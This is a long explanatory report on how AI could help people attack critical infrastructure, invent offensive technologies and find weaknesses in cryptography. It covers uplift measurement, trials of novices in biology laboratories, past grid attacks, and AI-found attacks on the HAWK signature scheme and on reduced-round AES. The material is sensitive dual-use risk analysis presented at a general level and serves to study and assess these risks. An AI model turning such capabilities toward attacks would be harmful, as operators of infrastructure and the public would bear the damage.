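# AI-enabled discovery of dangerous technologies and the threat to critical digital infrastructure

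## Cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and the meaning of uplift

Artificial intelligence (AI) can help people invent new means of attack and use existing ones faster. A tool, technique or piece of knowledge counts as an offensive technology when its main new effect is to make attacks possible, cheaper or more damaging. Governments worry most about attacks on critical infrastructure, the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as power, water, health care, finance and communications. Computers run nearly all of these systems, and attackers broke into some of them years before AI models could write working code. Researchers therefore describe AI's contribution as uplift, the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker achieves without it. Judging its size requires some knowledge of how attacks work and what attackers achieved without AI.

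### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or their configuration that an attacker could use. Many begin as mistakes in design or programming, and they can go unnoticed for years. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day. Finding a vulnerability does not by itself give an outsider access. The outsider also needs an exploit, which is a working way to use the vulnerability to get in or cause an effect, and writing one takes different skills from finding the flaw.

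Once the maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. The patch protects only the machines whose owners install it, and its release reveals to everyone else that the flaw existed. Attackers then look for machines that haven't been patched. In 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days. *Common cyber attacks*, an NCSC paper from 2016, reports that zero-days sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds, so mostly capable and well-funded attackers used them. When a flaw became public, others built reusable tools from it, sometimes within a few days, and anyone could download them.

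Attackers can also succeed without a flaw of this kind by guessing a password or misusing an ordinary feature, such as the small programs that office documents can contain.

### The stages of an intrusion

A cyberattack proceeds in stages. The attacker first studies the target, then enters its network, perhaps through an unpatched machine or an employee who opened a malicious email. Entry may give access only to an unimportant computer, so the attacker works out what else is on the network and who looks after it. The attacker then spreads from machine to machine and account to account; the most valuable account to capture is an administrator's. The last stage is the effect, which may be theft, extortion, the wiping of disks or, at an electricity company, the opening of a circuit breaker.

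The NCSC paper puts everything after the break-in into one stage. A finer division is more useful for infrastructure, because exploring the network and spreading through it can take up most of an attack's duration and give defenders most of their chances to detect the intruder.

### Office computers and industrial ones

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical processes, as opposed to office IT. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the basic unit as a control loop. In a water tank, a sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with the target level and sends a command to a valve or pump. The controller is very often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that operates equipment such as pumps, valves and motors. Staff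 watch the process and change its targets on a screen.

A mistake in operational technology (OT) can flood a street or injure somebody, whereas one in an office system might lose data. The people who run OT therefore put safety and continuous operation first, which makes them slow to change anything. They usually can't restart a misbehaving machine, as an office would, if it controls a continuous process. The vendor and the owner both have to test a patch before it is installed, and the owner often has to plan the necessary shutdown days or weeks ahead. Attackers need only a few days after a vulnerability is disclosed to exploit it, so they can attack before the owner starts installing the patch.

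The age of operational technology (OT) makes it harder to secure. According to NIST, typical IT components last three to five years, while OT lasts 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, partly because engineers built much of it for one particular use. Some OT runs on operating systems that vendors no longer patch. Older devices may lack encryption, error logs or even passwords, and may not have the computing power to add them. In some cases, owners lose the vendor's support if they install another company's security product.

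The protocols that industrial devices use to exchange commands are even older. Engineers designed several of the common ones decades ago for equipment that was never meant to connect to outside networks, as the security company ESET (2017) pointed out in its analysis of malicious software (malware) built for power grids. An attacker who reaches such a device may be able to control it by sending a correctly formed command, without exploiting a vulnerability.

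That isolation has largely gone because companies wanted remote access and the ability to monitor production from the office. Many hazardous plants still have a separate safety system, used only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit, although some newer designs exchange data with the ordinary controls. People can also often run equipment by hand, which mattered a great deal in Ukraine.

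### What attackers did before AI

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, was built to damage industrial equipment while hiding its presence. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) linked it to Iran's replacement of about 1,000 uranium centrifuges, more than a tenth of the peak number at the site. They were cautious because those centrifuges often broke anyway and the plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months. A year later, their organisation, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), stated as fact that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 machines. The control systems had no internet connection, so the malware would have had to arrive on a removable drive. If Natanz was the target, Stuxnet's developers knew things about the plant's equipment that international inspectors did not.

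On 23 December 2015 attackers opened the breakers at more than 50 substations belonging to three Ukrainian electricity distributors. About 225,000 customers lost power, and restoring it took six hours, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). Engineers drove to the substations to operate them by hand, and were still doing so more than two months later. The laboratory traces the attackers' preparations to May 2014, about 575 days before the outage, and lists 34 signs from that period that staff had a good chance of noticing. Investigators interviewed the companies' staff and concluded that several people had operated the breakers manually over remote connections, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert now published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The US government attributes the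 attack to Russian state actors.

A year later, part of Kyiv lost power for a little over an hour. CCDCOE's *Industroyer*, an entry in a legal database kept by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, estimates the loss at about a fifth of the city's consumption. ESET thought it highly probable that the cause was Industroyer, malware that could itself send commands to switches and breakers. So attackers had automated the final step of a grid attack by 2016 without modern AI, but writing the malware required deep knowledge of industrial control systems.

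The most expensive attack was on ordinary computers. NotPetya spread through unpatched Windows machines in 2017. According to BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, it caused more than $10 billion in damage and halted the shipping company Maersk for a week. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down its fuel lines in the United States after a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up a victim's systems and demand payment. The company paid $4.4 million. Neither attack required expertise in industrial equipment such as centrifuges.

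China's operations in American networks have been quieter. In February 2024 CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI warned about a group known as Volt Typhoon in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The group had entered the IT networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and in some cases had kept its access for at least five years. Once inside, it did little except explore the networks and renew its stolen passwords. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt physical operations in a crisis or war. CISA (2025) and its partners later described how Chinese state actors had maintained long-term access to infrastructure on several continents, in that case for espionage.

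States still account for most of this activity in the available counts. The NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting British critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, linked about 75% of them to states in a lecture that RUSI, a London defence institute, reported in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

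Attackers needed time and detailed knowledge of the target to cause a particular physical effect, but much less of both to make money or cause general havoc. Someone attacking a waterworks or its controllers would most want that detailed knowledge from an AI model.

### Measuring uplift

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. The comparison group should therefore have search engines, manuals and ordinary software, because real attackers have them. Almost any model will look dangerous if the comparison group lacks these tools.

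Suppose that 10% of a group's attempts succeed without AI and 15% succeed with it. The uplift is 5 percentage points. It is also a factor of 1.5, which is the measure that Vaccaro and colleagues prefer:

U = success with AI ÷ success without AI

Both figures are correct, but they can give very different impressions. A gain of 5 percentage points is a factor of 6 for a group that goes from 1% to 6%, but only about 1.08 for a group that goes from 60% to 65%.

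The starting success rate limits how large the uplift factor can be. A team that already succeeds in 60% of its attempts can never show a factor above 1.67, however good the AI, because nobody succeeds more than 100% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be able to detect. When uplift is measured by success rates, a fivefold increase is possible only if the starting rate is 20% or lower, so a threshold of that kind will catch help to beginners but miss help to experts. If someone could never have succeeded alone, the starting rate is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

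Neither figure includes the number of attempts. If a group makes a hundred attempts with a 10% success rate, it can expect ten successes. If AI raises the success rate to 15% and also saves enough labour for the group to make two hundred attempts, it can expect thirty. The damage triples, although the uplift per attempt is still 1.5.

AI developers use uplift as a criterion in their own safety rules, but sometimes define it loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one developer for setting its danger threshold at "material uplift" to a moderately skilled attacker without quantifying "material".

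### Uplift to novices, skilled groups and states

An average over all attackers would hide most of what matters. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the five levels of attacker used by the research organisation RAND: amateurs; a lone professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000; criminal syndicates and insiders; routine operations by leading state agencies; and those agencies' top-priority operations. For most purposes, a coarser split into novices, skilled groups and states is enough.

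The NCSC used a roughly similar split in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), which forecast how much AI would help each group over the next two years. Its scale ranks plain "uplift" above "moderate" and below "significant".

| Stage of attack | Most capable states | Other capable states, organised crime, firms selling to states | Less-skilled criminals and activists |
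|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Building malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Spreading through the network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The forecast ran only to 2025, but its pattern is still worth remembering. The NCSC expected novices to gain most in getting into a network and nothing in spreading through it, the stage at which the Ukrainian and Volt Typhoon operations required patience and skill. Testing such expectations requires measuring each group separately, as *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) did in a controlled trial with 157 participants.

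Even if AI improves novices' abilities the most, they won't necessarily cause the most harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that, for biological threats, states may gain less in relative terms because they already have more capability, but even a modest improvement can matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff, private data and advanced equipment. This reasoning applies fairly well to cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) similarly predicts that most catastrophic harm from cyberattacks would come from advanced attackers who use AI to remove bottlenecks and work at a larger scale. A beginner who gets into a badly protected water utility could still do real damage.

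### People with AI and AI alone

Uplift always involves a person, but an AI agent, meaning an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal, may need hardly any human direction. To distinguish uplift from what AI can do alone, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every study test the same tasks with people alone, AI alone, and people using AI.

In the group that rises from 10% to 15%, how much the people contribute depends on how often the agent succeeds by itself. If it succeeds 12% of the time, the people are adding something. If it succeeds 15% of the time, the uplift is still 1.5, but the people may be doing little more than passing on the agent's work, and an attacker could replace them with more copies of the agent. If it succeeds 40% of the time, the people are getting in its way, and a study of uplift would badly understate the danger.

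Researchers sometimes confuse how much AI helps human attackers with what AI can do alone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines uplift as AI making human attackers more effective and treats autonomous attack as a separate risk. Yet it measures uplift by testing AI agents on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a specially prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. The scores show what the agents can do alone, but not how much better a person would do with an agent than with a search engine.

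## How AI could speed up the invention of offensive technologies

How much faster AI could help people invent new means of attack depends on which parts of inventing it speeds up.

### The steps of an invention

An inventor begins by proposing candidates, such as suspected flaws in a program or molecules that might work as a drug. Most will be wrong, so the inventor checks them by calculation or simulation and discards as many as possible before spending money. The inventor then builds the remaining candidates and tests whether they work in realistic conditions. The inventor usually has to repeat these steps in light of the results. For other people to use the invention, somebody must also teach them how to make and operate it.

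AI has made it easy to propose candidates. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Scientists exploring new directions often asked the model what to investigate, whereas those working on a specific question usually brought their own idea and asked the model to improve it. Urbina and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, redirected a drug-design model towards toxicity and got tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. They did not synthesise any of them, so the toxicity was only predicted.

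Checking whether a proposed discovery works takes far more time and effort in some fields than in others. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* contrasts a mathematical proof, which can be checked using formal rules, with a prediction about what a protein does, which somebody has to test in a laboratory. Software is closer to the proof, because an attacker can run a suspected exploit against a private copy of the program and learn within seconds whether it works. An AI agent can therefore try, fail and adjust thousands of times without waiting for a person. Quick checks also help developers train models, because a computer can score every attempt automatically. The ease of checking largely explains why AI has already found flaws in widely used software and weaknesses in cryptography.

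Software also requires few of the later steps. A finished exploit is a file, so nobody has to manufacture it, and anyone with a copy can use it without much of the skill needed to write it.

Developing a physical technology takes materials that cost money and that suppliers may refuse to sell. It also takes a workshop or laboratory and people with the skill to use it. Some experiments take a long time no matter how clever their designer is.

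Automated laboratories could remove part of this burden. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built one in which AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the instruments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, thinks that such laboratories can reduce the expertise their users need, but points out that the Shanghai laboratory still needed people to configure it, restock its supplies and step in when equipment failed. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automation is still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and can be prohibitively expensive.

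### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose that design takes 40% of a project's time, and building and testing take the other 60%. If AI makes design ten times faster, the 40% shrinks to 4%. The project now takes 64% of its original time, so the total has fallen by only 36%. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the fraction of the original time that remains is

T = (1 − p) + p ÷ s

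and the whole project runs 1 ÷ T times as fast. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument about computer hardware in 1967.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up of that share | Time remaining | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 times | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 40% | Unlimited | 60% | 1.7 times |
| 95% | 10 times | 14.5% | 6.9 times |
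| 95% | Unlimited | 5% | 20 times |

Even instant design would not make the first project twice as fast. The same AI might make a software project about seven times as fast if it can help with nearly all of the work.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzes 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI models. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports results from an accompanying economic model. With present capabilities, AI would roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If it automated every step that isn't physical, output could rise up to 15- or 16-fold. These are scenarios rather than forecasts. In the sessions, scientists hardly used Claude for the 20% of tasks least suited to AI, which included most physical work.

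There is also some evidence that the bottleneck has begun to move. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research. According to Hall, about 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI's answers. The survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted keen AI users, and it recorded scientists' impressions rather than their output, but the answers fit the arithmetic. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise lists how to validate AI-generated ideas first among its questions for science funders.

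The formula assumes that the amount of building and testing stays the same, but AI could reduce that too. Suppose the 60% consists of ten rounds of experiments, and AI cuts them to five by choosing experiments better. Building and testing then take 30% of the original time and design takes 4%, so the project finishes in 34% of the original time instead of 64%, even though each round takes as long as before. For a physical technology, an AI with good judgement about experiments would therefore be more useful than one that produces thousands of ideas.

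AI agents don't yet show that judgement reliably. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects up to a decision point and asked them what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory decided. The test had only 20 tasks, and a laboratory's actual decision isn't always the best one. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it, so better training might close the gap fairly quickly. Everyday laboratory evidence is also messier and more ambiguous than published evidence, and tests based on published charts and images may miss this. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* therefore introduces a test built on raw data.

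Surveys of ordinary science may overstate the delay for somebody who wants to do harm. An attacker does not need to run years of safety trials, as a new medicine requires, or convince other scientists that a finding is correct.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some philosophers worry more about discovery in general than about any particular weapon. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are mixed blessings. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it.

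Bostrom hypothesizes that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. States also cannot reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, and human motives vary so much that a few people would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade.

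He describes several ways this could happen. In one, a technology makes mass destruction so easy that a small group can manage it. Nuclear weapons require materials that are very hard to produce, but physicists learned this only as their research progressed, and it could have turned out otherwise. In another, only powerful states have the technology, but each has a strong reason to strike first. This second danger doesn't depend on easy access, so keeping a technology away from amateurs would address only part of the problem.

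AI could increase both dangers by speeding up the invention of new technologies. It might also let small groups use technologies that only states could have used before.

Bostrom thinks that nobody has good grounds for being confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. The absence of a black ball so far is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems, because a sufficiently destructive one might have left nobody alive to observe it.

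One objection is that either of the remedies Bostrom discusses could help a tyranny take hold and last, as he acknowledges. He discusses much stronger global governance, and preventive policing thorough enough to catch nearly anybody who starts on a catastrophic project, which might require constant surveillance of the whole population. A person could therefore accept the hypothesis and still reject these remedies.

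In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim (2020) doubts that catastrophe requires a black ball. Modern societies depend on complex, tightly linked systems, and a failure in one can spread to the rest. Critical infrastructure fits this description well, as the spread of NotPetya showed.

### A century of progress in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could soon do so much research that a century's worth of technological progress happens in less than ten years. Some of those inventions would be dangerous, and governments would still need about as long as before to notice a danger, negotiate and pass laws. States began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years after nuclear weapons were first used in 1945. If everything else had moved ten times faster, diplomats would have had a little over two years to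 reach that agreement.

Physical limits may prevent AI from compressing a century of progress into a decade. That would be a tenfold speed-up, which by Amdahl's law requires AI to accelerate more than 90% of the work. A project that spends 60% of its time on building and testing would fall far short if AI could not speed up those steps. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that abundant AI research could get more out of each experiment and that robots could eventually do much of the physical work. Better use of experiments could start to matter soon, but robots require factories, machines and a lot of money. Their forecast is therefore most plausible for software and mathematics, and least plausible for technologies that depend on slow experiments.

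Faster progress isn't necessarily more dangerous overall. In Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell's economic model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), acceleration can raise the risk in any given year but typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. This is because the world spends less time at each dangerous level of technology, and because people have more reason to give up some consumption for safety as they get richer. The second effect depends on policy that responds well. If governments take as long to react as they did when technology moved slowly, much of the benefit disappears, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to be slow.

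### Hands-on skill as a barrier

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down, such as the feel for a delicate technique or the ability to guess why an experiment failed. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) studied past weapons programmes and concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge and poor organization held several of them back, even when they had plenty of money. If so, a model that gives perfect written instructions will help less than its test scores suggest.

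Jia, Bostock and Mak, researchers at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people rely too much on this barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn routine manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that the expert judgement needed to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years to develop. In their view, some harmful projects would not need that judgement. The question then is whether AI can guide a beginner through the routine work and supply enough judgement when something goes wrong.

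The best AI models already outscore human experts on some written science tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers models released up to October 2025. On its open-ended biology questions, people with PhDs or equivalent experience averaged 38%, and the best models scored about 60% higher, or roughly 61%. On questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment, the best models scored nearly 90% higher than the experts in relative terms.

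AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write plans for a laboratory experiment. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the AI group was less than 4.7 times as likely to succeed. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would have been about 54%, an uplift factor of 2.7.

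*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect on work done entirely at a computer. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The study's 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone, and with AI they beat experts in three of four comparisons. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. The assignment was also only partly random, since ten participants alternated between working with and without AI. Many participants probably made the answers worse, since the models often did better alone than the novices did with them.

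The laboratory results were much weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. The participants worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, without human guidance. They attempted five tasks, three of which formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed that sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The developers' safety filters were off, so they can't explain why the AI group did no better.

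With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. More people succeeded with AI in four of the five tasks, and in one of these they succeeded about six days sooner. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated an uplift factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered success somewhat or more than doubled it. The range excludes Vaccaro and colleagues' fivefold uplift, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

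Many participants seem to have failed for lack of hands-on skill, especially as both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch somebody do the work, as their most helpful resource. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports that many also chose the wrong materials or method. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and other researchers from SecureBio and RAND had read the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, participants needed only a computer to choose the materials and method. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting the materials right, and only 12 of them (21%) finished the task. According to the notebooks, just 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. If only those 29 count, the success rate for the hands-on work rises to 41%. This is an upper estimate, because people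 who chose correctly may also have been more skilful with their hands. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

This weakens the trial as evidence that laboratory inexperience is a lasting defence. But the trial doesn't support Jia and colleagues' argument much either, because most of the novices failed after eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, even though they didn't have to obtain materials or set the laboratory up. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more did better. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the one task they examined, and AISI's link may arise because more determined people both ask AI more questions and work harder. Only another randomized trial, with current models, could show how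 much difference the better advice makes.

All these comparisons concern beginners. Trained specialists can spot a wrong answer and already have the hands-on skill, so AI could save them time even if a beginner could not complete the whole process with its help.

### Inventions that protect

AI can also speed up the invention of protections, such as software patches, detectors and medicines. Bostrom has long argued for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Faster science might help defenders more than attackers if defenders have more money, more experts and better models.

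But protections usually require an extra step because somebody has to deliver them to everyone at risk. Amdahl's law applies here too. If AI cuts the time to write a patch from a week to an hour, but a water company needs six weeks to test it and schedule a shutdown, the wait falls from seven weeks to just over six. An attacker who needs only one unprotected target doesn't have to wait for anybody. Medicines take even longer because their makers have to show that they are safe.

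Defenders sometimes gain time by keeping details of a dangerous tool private, but coding agents might shorten that time. Some developers of biological AI tools publish only part of their methods, and AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that withholding the rest may offer less protection if agents can reconstruct the tools from the published part.

Some protections work even if no one can predict the next invention. Manual operation, which restored Ukraine's power in 2015, could also help after a new kind of attack. Utilities can prepare for manual operation now if they keep the equipment and trained staff.

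## AI-discovered weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep information secret and to prove where it came from. In 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in that mathematics, including some in systems that protect the internet.

### What cryptography protects

An engineer who logs in to a pumping station from home relies on encryption to keep the connection private. Banks use cryptography to hide payment details and stop anyone from altering an amount in transit. Manufacturers use it to sign software updates. A digital signature is data that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so a device can check that an update came from the manufacturer. Someone who could forge that signature could send malicious software to every device of the same make, and the devices would accept it as genuine.

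Some ciphers, such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), use one secret key that both sides share. Public-key systems use a pair of keys, one public and one secret, which lets strangers set up a private connection or check a signature. The two most widely used are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Each depends on a mathematical problem that seems to be hard, which for RSA is finding the prime factors of a very large number. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might show that they are not.

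A patch can fix mistakes that programmers make when they turn an algorithm into code. But a flaw in the algorithm's mathematics affects every correct implementation, and the only remedies are a larger key or a different algorithm.

Cryptographers measure an algorithm's strength in bits. An algorithm has n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^n steps. At 128 bits, that is about 3.4 × 10^38 steps, which would take a hypothetical machine doing a trillion steps a second about ten billion billion years. At 64 bits, it is about 1.8 × 10^19 steps, which the same machine would finish in about seven months. Because the measure depends on the best known attack, the discovery of a better one can immediately lower an algorithm's measured strength.

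### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography if anyone builds a large enough one. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) names Leo Ducas as a member of HAWK's international design team. NIST asked for additional schemes of this kind in 2022, and HAWK had reached the third round of the contest after two years of expert review.

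*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a better attack on the HAWK signature scheme in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, so users would need keys twice as large for the same protection, which would remove much of the scheme's appeal. For the small version, HAWK-256, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a reduction of about 67 million times. The larger versions remained impractical to attack.

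The researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Most of the human help was project management, such as advice on keeping track of ideas. One AI agent dismissed the central idea too early, but a second agent pursued it and found that it worked.

No control group tried to break HAWK without AI, so the case doesn't yield an uplift factor. The earlier review offers a rough comparison, but the reviewers had dozens of other candidates to examine and probably spent much less than two years of work on HAWK. The successful search cost less than a single zero-day did in 2016, but an attacker would also have to pay for searches that failed.

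Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and it was posted to NIST's public mailing list in late July, when the company published its results. HAWK had not been deployed, so no systems had to replace it. Human researchers have also found flaws late in such contests. They broke SIKE, an earlier candidate, in an hour on a laptop.

Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, which scrambles data in seven rounds instead of the ten in the full cipher that Anthropic studied. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best but still needs an impossible amount of data, so it doesn't threaten AES itself. At first the model kept concluding that no improvement was possible, and a researcher had to push it to continue.

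The model took about a week to find the AES result, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was right. The HAWK attack was easier to verify because a computer can run it from start to finish. Easy checking helps AI in cryptography as it does in software, but only when someone can carry out the attack. For attacks that are only theoretical, human reviewers could become the bottleneck.

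The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, unless it undermines all of the hard problems at once. Engineers are already replacing the old public-key systems, and they would much rather learn about a flaw in the replacements before installing them.

### Factoring records

RSA's designers and their successors published a series of large numbers as factoring challenges. Progress in factoring them gives a public measure of how close anyone is to breaking RSA. In 2020 researchers factored RSA-250, which has 250 decimal digits, or 829 bits.

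RSA-2048, the size in common use, takes its name from its length in bits. It is about two and a half times as long as RSA-250, but factoring it would take vastly more than two and a half times the work. With the best published method for ordinary computers, the general number field sieve, the work to factor a number N grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The formula gives about 2^79 steps for RSA-250 and 2^117 for RSA-2048, or about 230 billion times as many. This ratio is rough because the formula leaves out smaller terms, but if a group of computers took a month to factor RSA-250, the same group would need something like 20 billion years for RSA-2048.

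AI could help set a factoring record by improving the code or organising the computation. Even if it made the existing method a thousand times faster, RSA-2048 would still take about 200 million times as much work as RSA-250 did before the improvement. AI would have to find a substantially better method to make factoring RSA-2048 feasible, and people following the factoring records might have little warning of that.

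### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer scientists have long used an assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that many problems are hard. Refuting it weakens those arguments but does not by itself break deployed ciphers. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. According to the hypothesis, the hardest cases take at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. A method whose exponent grows more slowly than n refutes it.

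A faster method for solving 3-SAT puzzles could still be useless for breaking a cipher. Anyone can rewrite the task of finding a cipher's key as a 3-SAT puzzle, but the puzzle has far more variables than the key has bits. A cipher with a 128-bit key turns into a puzzle with thousands of variables, because the intermediate results of the calculation need variables too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a new method took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps to solve a puzzle with n variables. It would beat existing methods on large enough puzzles, but it would need about 2^750 steps for 10,000 variables, whereas trying every key takes 2^128.

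RSA never depended on the hypothesis. The number field sieve already factors a number in fewer than exponentially many steps in the number's length, which is why RSA keys are thousands of bits long while AES keys have 128 to 256. The hypothesis also concerns the hardest cases of a puzzle, whereas a cipher has to resist attack for nearly every key that people use.

### The December 2026 disclosure

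On 2 December 2026 the NSA (the US code-making and code-breaking agency), CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. But that same day the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to new algorithms.

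Three days later, two of the companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have therefore always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the algorithms chosen to resist quantum computers. The companies named no affected algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and said they were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop such attacks.

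Many people confused these findings with mathematical papers that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Those papers describe how a quantum computer could attack certain structured lattices. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and they underlie the main post-quantum standards. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten any deployed system.

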